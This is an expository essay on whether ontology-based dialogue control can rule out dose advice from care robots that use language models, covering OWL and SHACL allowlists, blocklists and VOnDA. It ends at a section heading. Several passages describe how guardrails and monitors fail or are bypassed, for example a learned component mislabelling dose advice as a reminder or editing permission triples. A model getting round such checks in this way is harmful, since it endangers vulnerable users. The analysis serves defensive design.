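# Whether ontology-based dialogue control can rule out unwanted behaviour in elderly-care robots that use language models

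## Companion robots, dialogue control and the meaning of "impossible by construction"

A companion robot keeps an older person company, at home or in a care facility, and often takes on small care tasks. Some, like the robotic seal PARO, cannot converse. Among those that talk is Hyodol, a soft doll that greets its owner at the door, sings, and gives reminders about meals and medication. Its South Korean maker says about 14,500 are in use, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). ElliQ, a tabletop robot, also suggests stretching exercises and connects its owner with relatives, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Forget Gen Z* (2026).

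Designers of companion robots want to ensure that the robots never do or say certain things, such as advising someone to change the dose of a medicine. One way to do this is ontology-based dialogue control. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, which a program can reason over. In a care robot it can cover medicines, appointments, relatives and the robot's own moves in a conversation, with rules that fix which moves are open to it at a given moment. The alternative is to let a model trained on data choose the move, the words, or both. Many recent robots combine the two approaches. The question is then how much the ontology and its rules can still rule out when part of the conversation comes from a large language model. Such a model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from learned probabilities.

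### How language models came into care robots

Before language models, talking robots for older people usually relied on either a hidden human operator, a setup researchers call "Wizard of Oz", or hand-written rules. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) traces the autonomous robots back to one that recognised 300 Japanese words with 47% accuracy. Later task-oriented robots, for reminders, weather reports and games, all used pre-written templates for what the person might say and what the robot would answer.

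Irfan and her co-authors also ran workshops with 28 Swedish-speaking people aged 65 and over to learn what they would want from a robot that could hold a real conversation. The participants wanted it to remember earlier conversations and ask follow-up questions, which templates do badly. They also wanted help with understanding a doctor's diagnosis, and suggestions about what to do. This is close to the medical advice that a designer would want to exclude, so the line between wanted and forbidden talk falls within what users ask for.

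*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots that use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then put to many uses. Language models are the main kind here. The review found five roles for these models. Open conversation is the most common, and the others are structured coaching, administering cognitive tests, turning a patient's talk into summaries for clinicians, and interpreting spoken commands for physical help such as feeding. In most systems, the developers added the model to an existing robot as a conversational module and left the action and control modules largely unchanged, which gave the robot much more freedom in speech but hardly any more in movement.

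The review describes one geriatric day-care unit where usability scores rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 over successive versions of a robot, and comprehension failures fell after the team added a language model. However, Qiu and colleagues call the safety mechanisms "relatively modest". Developers typically instruct the model in its prompt to avoid medical advice. Some restrict it to approved information sources, or route unclear requests to a safe stock reply. Few report how often these measures fail. One exception, a field study of a humanoid robot, found that 47% of logged user intents ended in the stock reply for low confidence, but this figure doesn't measure how often a robot says something forbidden.

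Scripted dialogue is also still in use. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) covers forty studies up to March 2026, 24 of them with robots. Eight of the forty systems used language models or other generative AI, all in papers from 2024 or later, and the rest used rules or older language-processing methods. Hyodol can converse through ChatGPT, but it also has scripts that the head of the company based on interviews with older people.

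### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an 80-year-old woman tells her robot, "I'm dizzy. Should I take just half my blood pressure pill?" Most practical spoken systems pass what she says through a chain of separate modules, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). The chain can consist of just speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis, but the older division into more modules shows more clearly where a rule could intervene.

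Speech recognition turns the sound into text. It is nearly always learned, meaning that a training procedure, not a programmer, sets its parameters. Chan and colleagues found that recognition failure was the technical barrier that studies in dementia care reported most consistently. If the recogniser transcribes "half" as "have", every later step works on the wrong sentence, even if its rules are sound.

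Language understanding turns the text into a structure that a program can handle. The usual unit is the dialogue act, a piece of conversation described by its function, such as greeting, reminding or asking. In VOnDA, a framework for ontology-based dialogue from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a dialogue act has a type, a topic and details. *VOnDA* (Kiefer, Welker and Biwer, 2019) gives the example of an offer to transport a tool to a workbench. The woman's sentence might become a question, about a dose, with the details "blood pressure pill" and "half". Today this step is usually learned too.

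The next component, the dialogue manager, keeps a record of the situation (who is present, what has been said, whether this morning's pill is already in the log) and selects the robot's dialogue act, which here might be "refer to nurse". The dialogue policy maps the recorded state to the next act. A programmer can write the policy by hand, or a training procedure can derive it from data. Care robots differ more in this policy than in any other part of the chain.

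The ontology lists the possible dialogue acts and the medicines, people and events they can be about. Rules over these facts determine the admissible set, which is the set of actions the controller permits at that moment. The word "ontology" is also used more loosely. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, note that a set of forms with slots to fill in, such as the destination and date of a journey, is sometimes called a "domain ontology". Such forms specify what a program should ask, but they need not contain any logic from which it could derive that an action is forbidden.

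Realisation turns the selected act into words, such as "I can't advise on doses. Shall I call your nurse?" A template can supply the words, or a language model can write a new sentence each time. Speech synthesis, which also usually uses a learned model, then produces the sound. Conventional programs still mostly control physical actions, such as turning the head or changing a light.

Kiefer and his co-authors chose hand-written rules for most of this because health and elderly care leave very little room for error and designers need control over the dialogue. Designers lose much of that control when a robot is built around a single language model, because the model turns the transcript directly into a reply and no separate component holds a dialogue act that a rule could inspect. Some recent speech models also include the recogniser and synthesiser. In *Voice Agents*, a survey of such systems,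 Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that the integrated models keep tone of voice and allow overlapping talk, which a chain of modules tends to lose, but make it harder to trace a decision to the component that made it. In a chain, however, delays and errors add up from module to module.

### Impossible and merely rare

"The robot never gives dose advice" can be a report of what happened in testing or a statement about how the machine is built. The second kind needs a definition. Treat the robot as a function whose output depends on four things: the input *x*, the recorded state *s*, the settings *θ* of all the learned parts, and the random draws *r* that a language model uses when it picks tokens. Let *B* be the set of excluded outputs. The excluded behaviour is impossible by construction if

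f(x, s, θ, r) ∉ B for every x, s, θ and r.

The demanding part is that the guarantee must hold for every *θ*. A test covers only one trained model, which the supplier may replace next month, and a guarantee that depended on that model would then lapse. Behaviour that is impossible by construction must remain impossible even if the model is badly trained, untrained or tampered with.

Simple machines can meet this standard. For example, a robot's loudspeaker might only be able to play one of 200 recordings, chosen by a neural network that outputs a number from 1 to 200. If none of the recordings mentions a dose, the robot can't give dose advice, however the network is trained and whatever the user asks. The guarantee depends entirely on the parts that stay fixed, here the recordings and the code that looks them up, so a bug in that code would void it.

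An instruction in a prompt does not make unwanted behaviour impossible by construction, because the instruction has no effect under some settings of the model. It also does not usually reduce the probability of that behaviour to zero in the model actually in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and found that many questions had a small but non-zero chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, including questions the model usually refused.

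Small chances add up. If contact *i* goes wrong with probability *pᵢ*, and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault in *n* contacts is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). With the same probability *p* each time, this becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Assume, purely for illustration, that a robot gives dose advice in 1 contact out of 10,000. For *n*, the head of ElliQ's maker told Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, that the robot makes contact with its user 45 times a day, or 16,425 times a year. Then

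1 − 0.9999^16,425 ≈ 0.81.

So a robot that behaves properly 99.99% of the time has about an 81% chance of giving its owner dose advice at least once within a year. A thousand such robots would together do so four or five times a day. Nobody would mind that error rate if the mistake were a stale joke, but it is hard to see who would accept it for advice about heart medicine.

Testing would probably not reveal the problem either, because a trial of 1,000 contacts with this robot would be free of faults about nine times out of ten. Reducing the chance of a fault in a year to 1% would require a fault rate of roughly 1 in 1.6 million contacts. Showing that by trial alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 4.9 million consecutive fault-free contacts, or some 300 years of one robot's service.

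Jones and colleagues shorten the testing by measuring how likely each test question is to draw out the behaviour, then extrapolating from the worst ones to a much larger number of questions. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. That is useful, but a tenfold error matters here. If the fault rate in the example were ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000 contacts, the yearly chance would drop from 81% to 15%. The result is also still an estimate of a rate, for one model and one kind of question.

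The weakest assumption in this calculation is that faults are independent. Real faults probably cluster, because the same person asks the same awkward question every morning. Suppose the fault occurs in only one household in a hundred, and there in one contact out of a hundred. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but a randomly chosen household has only about a 1% chance of any fault in a year, while an affected household has around 164. The 81% is therefore best read as an illustration of scale. Clustering changes which households experience faults, but faults remain possible.

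### The action, the words and the effect

The definition does not specify what *B* contains. "Advising a change of dose" could name a dialogue act that the manager selects, a sentence that the loudspeaker produces, or a change in what the woman swallows. What anyone can guarantee about the robot depends on which of these is meant. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew a related distinction between what a speaker says, does in saying it, and brings about by saying it.

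Actions are the easiest to exclude. If the manager works with a fixed list of dialogue acts, checking whether the next one is "advise dose change" only requires comparing two names. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove more generally that a monitor that sees every action before it happens, and can stop it, can enforce a ban on any named set of actions exactly, blocking all of those actions and no others. The proof depends on all of these conditions, so it does not cover a robot that can also send speech to the loudspeaker by a route that bypasses the monitor.

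The same reasoning applies to actions other than speech. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose authors include two employees of ElliQ's maker, reports that ElliQ cannot access its user's financial data even when the user asks it to. If the robot has no connection to a bank, this holds whatever the language model produces.

What the robot says is harder to control. Suppose the dialogue manager selects "reassure", which is permitted, and a language model words it as "Don't worry, half a pill will be fine today." No forbidden act appears in the log, but the user has still heard advice about her dose. A guarantee about acts therefore covers speech only if something also constrains the wording.

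A ban on particular phrases can do part of this exactly, since a simple program can check any sentence for the string "half a pill". But the ban misses "I'd go easy on the tablets this morning", and it blocks "Your doctor has prescribed half a pill", which may be a correct reminder. The designers want a rule about meaning. Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. They prove that no such algorithm exists for several rules about meaning or behaviour, such as a ban on exactly the false sentences of arithmetic.

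Relying too heavily on that theorem would be a mistake for a care robot. Its replies are short, so the number of possible replies is finite, and Amer and colleagues point out that an exact filter then exists in principle. But nobody has the list such a filter needs, and making it would mean deciding, for every sentence the robot could say in every situation, whether it amounts to dose advice. A designer can avoid that work by passing only sentences that a person has approved beforehand. This makes the excluded words impossible, but it also blocks a great many harmless sentences.

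None of these checks covers the effect on the person. The robot might say, truthfully, "Your blood pressure was low this morning", and the woman might then skip her pill. It might repeat a reminder because the first pill was never logged, and she might take a second one. Neither sentence advises a change of dose. Amer and colleagues do have a result about effects, but it assumes an idealised recipient who carries out every instruction exactly, without limits of time or memory, and they say it is "not a theorem about persuasion". A robot cannot guarantee effects because what the woman does depends on her memory, her mood and what her daughter told her on the phone, none of which is part of the machine.

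Sometimes a designer can control an effect as if it were an action. Amer and colleagues note that if a monitor can observe and stop what the recipient does next, the exact guarantee for actions applies to that step. For example, a locked dispenser that releases only the prescribed pills could make it impossible for the woman to get a second pill from the same supply, whatever the robot had said, though it could not ensure that she swallowed the first.

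## How an ontology states what a robot may do

To ban an act exactly, engineers need an exact way to determine which acts the robot may perform. In a robot with ontology-based control, a program derives these acts from statements that engineers write in two standard languages, RDF for facts and OWL for the ontology. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) designed both for the Web, where information is always incomplete, and some of the properties that suit the Web make it awkward to forbid something.

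### Facts, classes and what follows from them

RDF stores each fact as a triple of subject, property and value, such as "act1, about, morningDose". A set of triples forms a graph, and under W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) a graph amounts to the claim that all its triples are true. A triple links only two things, so to record who took which pill at what time, an engineer has to create an item for the event and attach each detail to it with a separate triple. RDF 1.2 also lets a graph describe a claim without asserting it. A care robot could use this to record that a woman says she has taken her pill, while leaving open whether she has.

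OWL adds classes of things and a logic for relating them. An OWL ontology combines general axioms, which hold for whole classes, with facts about individuals. Engineers write the axioms in advance, while the robot's software supplies new facts all day. A very small ontology for a care robot could have the classes Remind, AskWellbeing, CallNurse and AdviseDose for its dialogue acts, a class AdmissibleAct for whatever the robot may do, and four axioms:

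- Every Remind is an AdmissibleAct.
- Every AskWellbeing is an AdmissibleAct.
- Every CallNurse is an AdmissibleAct.
- Nothing is both an AdviseDose and an AdmissibleAct.

The last axiom makes the two classes disjoint. Suppose the software adds the facts that act1 is a Remind and act2 is an AdviseDose. Both are candidate acts that the robot has not yet carried out.

A reasoner is a program that works out what such an ontology entails. Under W3C's definition, one graph entails another if the second is true in every possible arrangement of the world that makes the first true. Here the reasoner derives that act1 is an AdmissibleAct, because a world in which act1 was a Remind but not admissible would break the first axiom. It derives from the disjointness axiom that act2 is not an AdmissibleAct. Together, these conclusions entail that act1 and act2 are different acts, which the ontology does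 not state explicitly.

Many OWL reasoners prove conclusions by contradiction. To test whether act1 is admissible, such a reasoner adds the assumption that it is not and checks whether this contradicts the axioms and facts. If it does, act1 must be admissible. For the full language this search can take very long, which is a problem for a robot that has to reply within about a second. But the four axioms above fit into OWL 2 EL, a restricted version in which reasoning time grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology.

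The same axioms and facts always have the same consequences, so this step carries none of the small chances of random failure that add up over a year of conversation. However, those consequences may differ from what the engineer intended.

### Acts that nobody has classified

Suppose a software update gives the robot a new act, SuggestDose, which is a gentler form of dose advice, and nobody writes an axiom about it. The robot then evaluates act3, an instance of SuggestDose. All four axioms are consistent with act3 being an AdmissibleAct and also with it not being one, so the reasoner can derive neither conclusion. A person would guess from the name that the act should be forbidden, but the reasoner doesn't interpret names.

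OWL works under the open-world assumption, so a statement that does not follow from the ontology is undecided, not false. Most databases work under the closed-world assumption, which treats missing statements as false. For example, if a railway timetable lists no train at 9:15, there is no train at 9:15. An engineer used to databases could easily mistake the four OWL axioms for a complete list of what the robot may do.

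Closing the list inside OWL takes two steps. The engineer first adds an axiom that every AdmissibleAct is a Remind, an AskWellbeing or a CallNurse. This alone does not exclude act3, because OWL classes can overlap and act3 might be both a Remind and a SuggestDose. The engineer must also declare SuggestDose disjoint from each of those three classes. The ban therefore covers a new kind of act only if someone has remembered to write axioms about it, so the original problem of acts that nobody had written about remains.

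The same difficulty affects the names of individuals. In OWL, two names may denote the same thing unless the ontology declares or entails that they are different. An ontology could list individual acts instead of classes and define AdmissibleAct as containing exactly *remind*, *askWellbeing* and *callNurse*. The reasoner still could not derive that *suggestDose* is outside AdmissibleAct, because *suggestDose* might be another name for *remind*. It could derive this if the ontology also declared that all four acts are different.

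This matters for the pill log. To detect double doses, an engineer might write an axiom that each morning has at most one blood pressure pill. One morning the woman takes two, and her dispenser logs them as pill7 and pill8. The reasoner concludes that pill7 and pill8 are the same pill, so it doesn't find the contradiction that the engineer expected to trigger an alarm.

### New facts and contradictions

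Permissions in care often lapse. Once the woman has taken her morning pill, another reminder could lead her to take a second one. In OWL, a new fact cannot withdraw a permission, so recording that she has taken the dose would not remove the robot's permission to remind her.

Suppose act1 is a reminder about morningDose, and the software then adds that morningDose is a TakenDose. The reasoner still derives that act1 is admissible. Each new statement can only reduce the number of possible worlds that fit the ontology, and whatever was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. In symbols, where *O* is the ontology, *φ* a conclusion, *N* any set of new statements and ⊨ means "entails":

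if O ⊨ φ, then O ∪ N ⊨ φ.

Logicians call this property monotonicity. Under a related condition in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026), OWL and every other language built on RDF may add to the conclusions of plain RDF but may not cancel any of them.

An engineer who notices the problem might add a fifth axiom stating that no Remind about a TakenDose is an AdmissibleAct. But the first axiom still applies, so the ontology now entails both that act1 is admissible and that it is not. No possible world fits the ontology, which makes it inconsistent. An inconsistent ontology entails every statement, because "every world that fits the ontology makes *φ* true" holds trivially when no world fits. Proof by contradiction leads to the same result. To check whether act2, the dose advice, is admissible, the reasoner assumes that it is not and looks for a contradiction. It finds the existing one about act1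 and returns yes, so an error in the rules for reminders permits the robot to advise on a dose.

Testing can easily miss this conflict, because the five axioms are consistent by themselves and the ontology stays consistent until the robot first considers a reminder about a dose that is already in the log. Engineers can guard against this by defining a class for such reminders, say RemindTaken. A reasoner can then report in advance that the class cannot have any members, which is a sign that two axioms conflict.

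W3C warns that although a contradiction entails everything, this does not make it necessary, "or even permissible", to draw any conclusion from it. According to W3C's companion document on concepts, RDF implementations "may or may not detect inconsistencies". Many OWL reasoners stop with an error when they find one. A simpler rule engine may continue and return both that act1 is admissible and that it is not.

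A better repair is to make the permission depend on a fact that must be present. The engineer drops the fifth axiom and changes the first to "every Remind about a DueDose is an AdmissibleAct". For each exchange, the software builds a new graph and enters morningDose as a DueDose only if the dispenser reports that the pill is still in its compartment. After the woman has taken the pill, that fact is missing and the permission no longer follows. This does not conflict with monotonicity, because W3C defines an RDF graph as a static snapshot, so a graph without the triple is a different graph. But the ontology cannot replace one graph with another. The software must build the new graph and run the reasoner again. If it reuses an answer stored before she took the pill, the old permission remains in force.

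Another option is a rule language that can draw conclusions from the absence of a fact. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules* (2026) describes one, in which an engineer could write that a reminder is admissible if there is no record that the dose was taken. Once the dose is recorded as taken, the rule no longer concludes that the reminder is admissible. The rules run in layers ordered by their dependencies, and each layer runs until it produces nothing new, so a test for a missing fact can run after the rules that might supply it. The February 2026 draft had only a placeholder for the formal definition of negation, so for now the exact behaviour of such tests would depend on the tool.

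For a care robot, the more serious objection to the NOT rule is that it permits a reminder when the dispenser loses its connection and no record arrives. That reminder could lead someone to take a second pill. The DueDose axiom does not permit a reminder in that situation.

### Two ways of using the reasoner

The robot's software has to turn what the reasoner derives into a decision about each act *a*, and it can do this in two ways:

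- **Blocklist:** permit *a* unless O ⊨ "*a* is not an AdmissibleAct".
- **Allowlist:** permit *a* only if O ⊨ "*a* is an AdmissibleAct".

With the original four axioms, both methods permit the reminder and stop the AdviseDose act. They differ on act3, the SuggestDose act that nobody classified. The blocklist lets it through because the reasoner cannot prove that it is inadmissible, and the woman hears a suggestion about her dose. The allowlist stops it because the reasoner cannot prove that it is admissible either.

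| Situation | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| A Remind act | permits | permits |
| An AdviseDose act | refuses | refuses |
| A SuggestDose act, with no axiom about it | permits | refuses |
| The reasoner finds no proof in the time available | permits | refuses |
| The ontology is inconsistent | refuses every act | permits every act |

The allowlist fails closed in the third and fourth situations, meaning that the robot does less than it might when information or a proof is missing. Security engineers have recommended such defaults since the 1970s. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* reprints the original argument. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permissions usually leads to a refusal, and users soon complain, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions usually lets something through and can go unnoticed for a long time.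 If someone forgets to classify a new quiz, a bored user will complain within days, but if the robot relies on a list of bans and someone leaves out SuggestDose, the mistake may go unnoticed until a person has taken the wrong dose.

Massacci also questions whether the principle suits machines that control physical things. Refusing a request for control, unlike refusing a request for information, may leave people worse off. One of Massacci's examples is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019, in which software acting on faulty sensor data pushed the aircraft into a dive despite the pilots' attempts to override it. The care robot could fail in a similar way if an engineer made CallNurse admissible only when the duty roster shows a nurse at work. If the roster failed to load, the allowlist would block a call for help. The axiom for CallNurse should therefore have no conditions, and an emergency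 button should probably not depend on the reasoner.

With the allowlist, the program around the reasoner refuses act3 because the reasoner finds no proof that the act is allowed. The program is using closed-world reasoning for this one question, while reasoning within OWL remains open-world. W3C leaves such decisions to the software. An application does not have to make an inference just because it is valid, and the specification neither requires nor prohibits any particular operation on a graph. The ontology file alone therefore does not show whether a robot excludes SuggestDose, since two robots could load the same file and differ on this point.

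With an allowlist, AdviseDose would be refused even without the disjointness axiom, since nothing makes it admissible. The axiom is still useful if a later editor mistakenly writes that every AdviseDose is an AdmissibleAct, which would otherwise silently permit dose advice. Together, the axiom and the mistaken statement imply that the class AdviseDose can have no members, and a reasoner can report this before the robot goes back to its user.

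In the last row of the table the allowlist is the dangerous choice, because an inconsistent ontology provides a "proof" that every act is admissible. The remedy is to ask both questions and permit *a* only if

O ⊨ "*a* is an AdmissibleAct" and O ⊭ "*a* is not an AdmissibleAct".

The second test matters only when the ontology is inconsistent, because a consistent ontology never entails both statements. An inconsistent ontology entails both, so the robot refuses every action, including CallNurse, which is another reason for a separate emergency button. The double test is therefore equivalent to checking consistency before using the allowlist.

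### What SHACL validation adds

SHACL is a language for checking RDF data and has been a W3C standard since 2017. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a draft of the next version. An engineer writes conditions, called "shapes", and a validator checks a graph against them and reports every violation. The validator works with the triples present in the graph, and running a reasoner first is optional.

A shape for the example could require every proposed act to be an instance of AdmissibleAct. The validator passes act1 because one triple makes it a Remind and another makes Remind a subclass of AdmissibleAct. It finds no such chain for act3 and reports a violation, which the robot's software still has to act on. The outcome is the same as with the allowlist, but here the standard defines the missing link as an error, and the requirement is in a file that a reviewer can read.

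Shapes can also catch faults that an OWL reasoner does not report. If every reminder must concern a medicine and one reminder lists none, the reasoner infers that an unnamed medicine exists, whereas a SHACL validator can report the omission. If a morning may have at most one pill, the validator counts pill7 and pill8 as two pills and reports a violation. A "closed" shape allows only the properties on its list. A closed shape for reminders would reject a Remind act with an extra property, newDose, whose value is "half", but the reasoner would still derive that the act is admissible, because every Remind act is.

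However, a validator misses some contradictions that a reasoner finds. Suppose act4 has two labels, Remind and AdviseDose. The reasoner uses OWL's disjointness axioms and finds a contradiction. The basic SHACL check does not use those axioms, so the validator finds the chain from Remind to AdmissibleAct and passes the act. To prevent this, the engineer has to add a condition that no proposed act may be an AdviseDose, which SHACL can express with `sh:not`.

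A validator can also report success without having checked anything. A shape applies only to the items it targets. If it targets the class ProposedAct and the software fails to give act3 that label, then under W3C's definitions the validator has nothing to check and reports no violation. The same happens if someone switches the shape off during debugging and forgets to switch it back on. If the shape contains a syntax error, the result is undefined, and W3C recommends but does not require that the validator signal a failure. A validator that runs out of memory may also signal a failure, but this does not appear as a violation in the report, and tools differ in how they signal it.

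Code that only looks for violations is still a blocklist. Safer code passes the act directly to the validator, so the shapes' targeting doesn't matter. It continues only if it receives a complete report with the value "conforms". It should also confirm that the shapes are well formed and active before the robot starts.

### What the exclusion depends on

An allowlist can make it impossible for the robot to perform any dialogue act not on the list, provided that the axioms, the reasoner and the calling code are correct and that no learned component can change them.

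With an allowlist, reviewers can concentrate on the axioms that could make an act an AdmissibleAct. Some of these are easy to overlook. If an editor makes SuggestDose a subclass of Remind, because a suggestion seemed like a kind of reminder, every SuggestDose becomes admissible. A subtler mistake can occur when an engineer wants only admissible acts to carry a nurse's approval, and so declares AdmissibleAct as the "domain" of the property approvedBy. Under W3C's definition of a domain, this declaration implies that anything with an approvedBy triple is an AdmissibleAct. If the software attaches such a triple to act3, the reasoner infers that act3 is an AdmissibleAct, and the robot may go ahead.

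The facts given to the reasoner also need protection, because the reasoner relies on the label attached to each act. If a language model both proposes an act and chooses its label, it can label dose advice as a Remind. The advice could then pass the allowlist even though AdviseDose is excluded. A fixed table that links each executable act to its class avoids this.

Write access is a related danger, because OWL axioms in RDF are ordinary triples. A learned component that can write freely to the graph can add the triple that makes SuggestDose a subclass of AdmissibleAct. Engineers can keep the axioms in a separate, read-only graph and accept only certain kinds of facts from learned components. SHACL needs similar care, because data can contain a triple that points to further shapes, and W3C recommends that validators include them. Those shapes could contain the triple that switches off the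 check on proposed acts.

The reasoner must be sound, meaning that everything it derives follows from its premises. Finding every consequence matters less with an allowlist, because a missed permission only makes the robot more restricted, but the double test does rely on the reasoner finding contradictions. Some extensions of OWL, such as unrestricted SWRL rules, make it impossible for any program to answer every question, so the calling code needs a time limit and must refuse when time runs out. Test suites give only partial assurance. W3C cautions that a SHACL tool may pass all the tests and still not conform fully to the specification.

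If an ontology is small, engineers can run the reasoner on every combination of act and situation in advance, so the robot doesn't have to run it. Five acts and six yes-or-no facts about the situation give 5 × 2⁶ = 320 combinations, and a nurse and an engineer can read the resulting table line by line. This becomes impractical as the number of facts grows, since the same five acts with 20 facts would give more than five million combinations.

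The calling code must send every act through the check, use current facts, and refuse any act that the check does not clearly allow. It can then pass the set of admissible acts to a hand-written dialogue manager, such as one built with VOnDA, or convert the set into an action mask, a list of zeros and ones that sets the probability of forbidden actions to exactly zero. This code may be only a few dozen lines long, but if the programmer forgets one branch, an act could bypass every axiom.

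## Dialogue managers written by hand on an ontology

In VOnDA, the German framework for ontology-based dialogue, engineers write rules that generate the robot's possible next moves. The robot cannot choose a move that no rule has generated, and VOnDA does not use a reasoner to decide which acts are admissible. Kiefer and colleagues had businesses in mind as well as health and elderly care, since a bad reply can also damage customers' trust in a company. In the CARESSES project, which tested talking robots in English and Japanese care homes in 2019, engineers and nursing experts also wrote the robots' sentences in advance. Neither system let a language model compose the replies, so both can help show what can still go wrong when people have written everything the robot says.

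### How VOnDA chooses a move

VOnDA records the situation in an RDF store, which its developers call the information state. It holds facts about the user, the conversation so far, sensor readings and earlier sessions. Kiefer and Willms explain in *Implementing Diverse Robotic Interactive Systems Using VOnDA* that the program never deletes or overwrites a fact in this store. When the dispenser reports that the woman has taken her morning pill, the program adds the new value with the current time, and from then on the rules work with the latest value. In OWL, a new fact cannot withdraw a permission. The program avoids this problem because it tests every rule afresh against current values. The old values remain in the store, so the robot can refer back to last week's conversation.

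Any relevant change in the store sets the rules going. Each rule has a condition and an action. A care robot might have these three:

- If the morning pill is due and still in the dispenser, propose a reminder.
- If the user has mentioned dizziness, record that she is unwell.
- If the user is unwell, propose calling the nurse.

Suppose the woman says she is dizzy before she has taken her pill. On the first pass, the program proposes the reminder and records that she is unwell. That new fact can satisfy the condition of another rule, so the program runs all the rules again, and on the second pass it also proposes calling the nurse. It stops when a complete pass adds no proposal and changes no fact, which is called a fixed point. Engineers therefore don't have to work out the right order for the rules, but a rule can have effects through a chain of other rules that its writer never looked at.

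A proposal is a labelled block of code that the program has prepared but not yet run, or "frozen". When no more rules apply, a statistical component picks one proposal and the code inside it runs. Kiefer and Willms write that this component can be anything from a small probabilistic model to a deep neural network, and that it can use everything in the information state. It could learn, for instance, that this user responds better to reminders after breakfast. A careful engineer would repeat the important tests inside the code, because the situation can change before it runs. For example, the woman may take her pill after the program proposes a reminder but before the robot gives it.

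The code that runs usually produces a dialogue act. In one of Kiefer and Willms's examples, the act is a yes-or-no question about whether someone is nearby, with gaps for the person's title and surname. The program fills the gaps from the store, and hand-written templates turn the act into a sentence such as "Is Mrs Smith nearby?"

### What the rules exclude

Whatever its settings, the statistical component can choose only from the proposals that the rules make in the current state, provided that the surrounding code accepts nothing else. If the rules make only one proposal, the component has no choice to make. If no rule proposes dose advice in any state, neither bad training data nor tampering with the model can make the component choose it.

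New acts are also safe by default. If someone adds SuggestDose to the ontology but writes no rule for it, the dialogue manager never proposes it.

The rules are harder to trust than the statistical component. VOnDA compiles them into Java, a general-purpose programming language, and they can call any other Java code. A rule can also change a fact or call another program immediately, without making a proposal. An engineer could therefore write a rule that sends the woman's question to an online language model and passes the answer straight to the loudspeaker. The answer would bypass the statistical component, and no axiom in the ontology would stop it.

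A reviewer can use a reasoner to determine whether a small OWL ontology allows an act. For arbitrary program code, a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no general method can determine whether the code will ever produce a given output. People can still determine this for short rules written in a plain style, as most dialogue rules probably are, but ruling out unwanted behaviour then depends on engineers keeping to that style.

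OWL supplies the vocabulary in VOnDA, a smaller role than it has in the allowlist. The compiler uses the ontology's classes and properties to infer the type of each variable in a rule, and an engineer can write one rule for a whole class of acts. Adding an axiom that nothing is both an AdviseDose and an AdmissibleAct would not change the robot's behaviour unless a rule tested for it.

Bans that depend on the situation, such as "never remind her of a dose she has taken", need even more care. Kiefer and Willms describe VOnDA's rules as "always on", since every change in the store can trigger any of them. One rule may propose a reminder at eight o'clock. A colleague may later write a rule for small talk at breakfast that also ends in a reminder, and forget to test whether she has taken the pill. Kiefer and Willms mention "bail-out" rules that keep a group of rules from running in certain states,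 but someone has to choose the right rules and states. It seems safer to check the act once more after the component has chosen it and just before the robot speaks, because every proposal has to pass that point, although even this check doesn't catch a rule that calls the loudspeaker directly.

A template can still produce an unwanted sentence if its gaps are filled with the wrong words. "Time for your [medicine]" is harmless as long as the name of the medicine comes from a fixed list. If a learned language-understanding module can write "half pill" into that field, the robot will say "Time for your half pill", even though a person approved every other word.

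### VOnDA with children who have diabetes

The fullest figures on VOnDA in use come from PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle), a project for children with type 1 diabetes. *A Cloud-based Robot System for Long-term Interaction* (Kaptein, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system supported 48 children aged 6 to 14 in the Netherlands and Italy. The children met a small humanoid robot, NAO, in hospitals and at camps. At home they used an animated copy of it on a tablet, with quizzes, sorting games and a diabetes diary. VOnDA coordinated the system without a hidden operator. Kaptein and colleagues say it is practical to keep medical knowledge in explicit symbols because, if hospitals differ on what counts as a good blood sugar level, someone can simply change the definition. A trained model would probably need new data and new training.

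Each child used the system for two and a half to three months. Kiefer and Willms count 1,042 sessions, with the robot addressing the child about 38 times per session. That makes about 40,000 utterances, drawn from around 4,800 different ones per language, excluding repetitive feedback during games. At ten seconds per utterance, a nurse could read all the different utterances for one language in about 13 hours, but nobody can read everything a language model might say.

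The team also never had to restart the server during the final three-month trial, even with 40 users logged in at once.

None of these figures measures how often replies were wrong or harmful. PAL also had an easier task than a companion robot for older people. The children mostly pressed buttons and typed free text only about ten times per session, so the system had few chances to misunderstand them, whereas a robot that an older person talks to can misunderstand any sentence. Kiefer and Willms make a similar point about another VOnDA system, a robotic arm that hands medical supplies to staff in a rehabilitation clinic. Its rules can be fully deterministic, but its reliability then depends mostly on the speech recogniser, and it still needs an emergency button.

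PAL's design also shows how learned components can undermine hand-written rules. Almost all its components both read from and write to one shared RDF database, and the team replaced hand-made components with learned ones as data came in. A learned component that writes to the database can change which rules' conditions are met, and so which acts the rules propose. If such a component wrongly recorded that a child had already measured her blood sugar, a rule might not propose the reminder she needed. Such an error can't produce an act that no rule proposes in any state, but it can make the system break a ban or fail in a duty that depends on the recorded state, however well the engineers wrote the rule.

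### CARESSES and its tree of sentences

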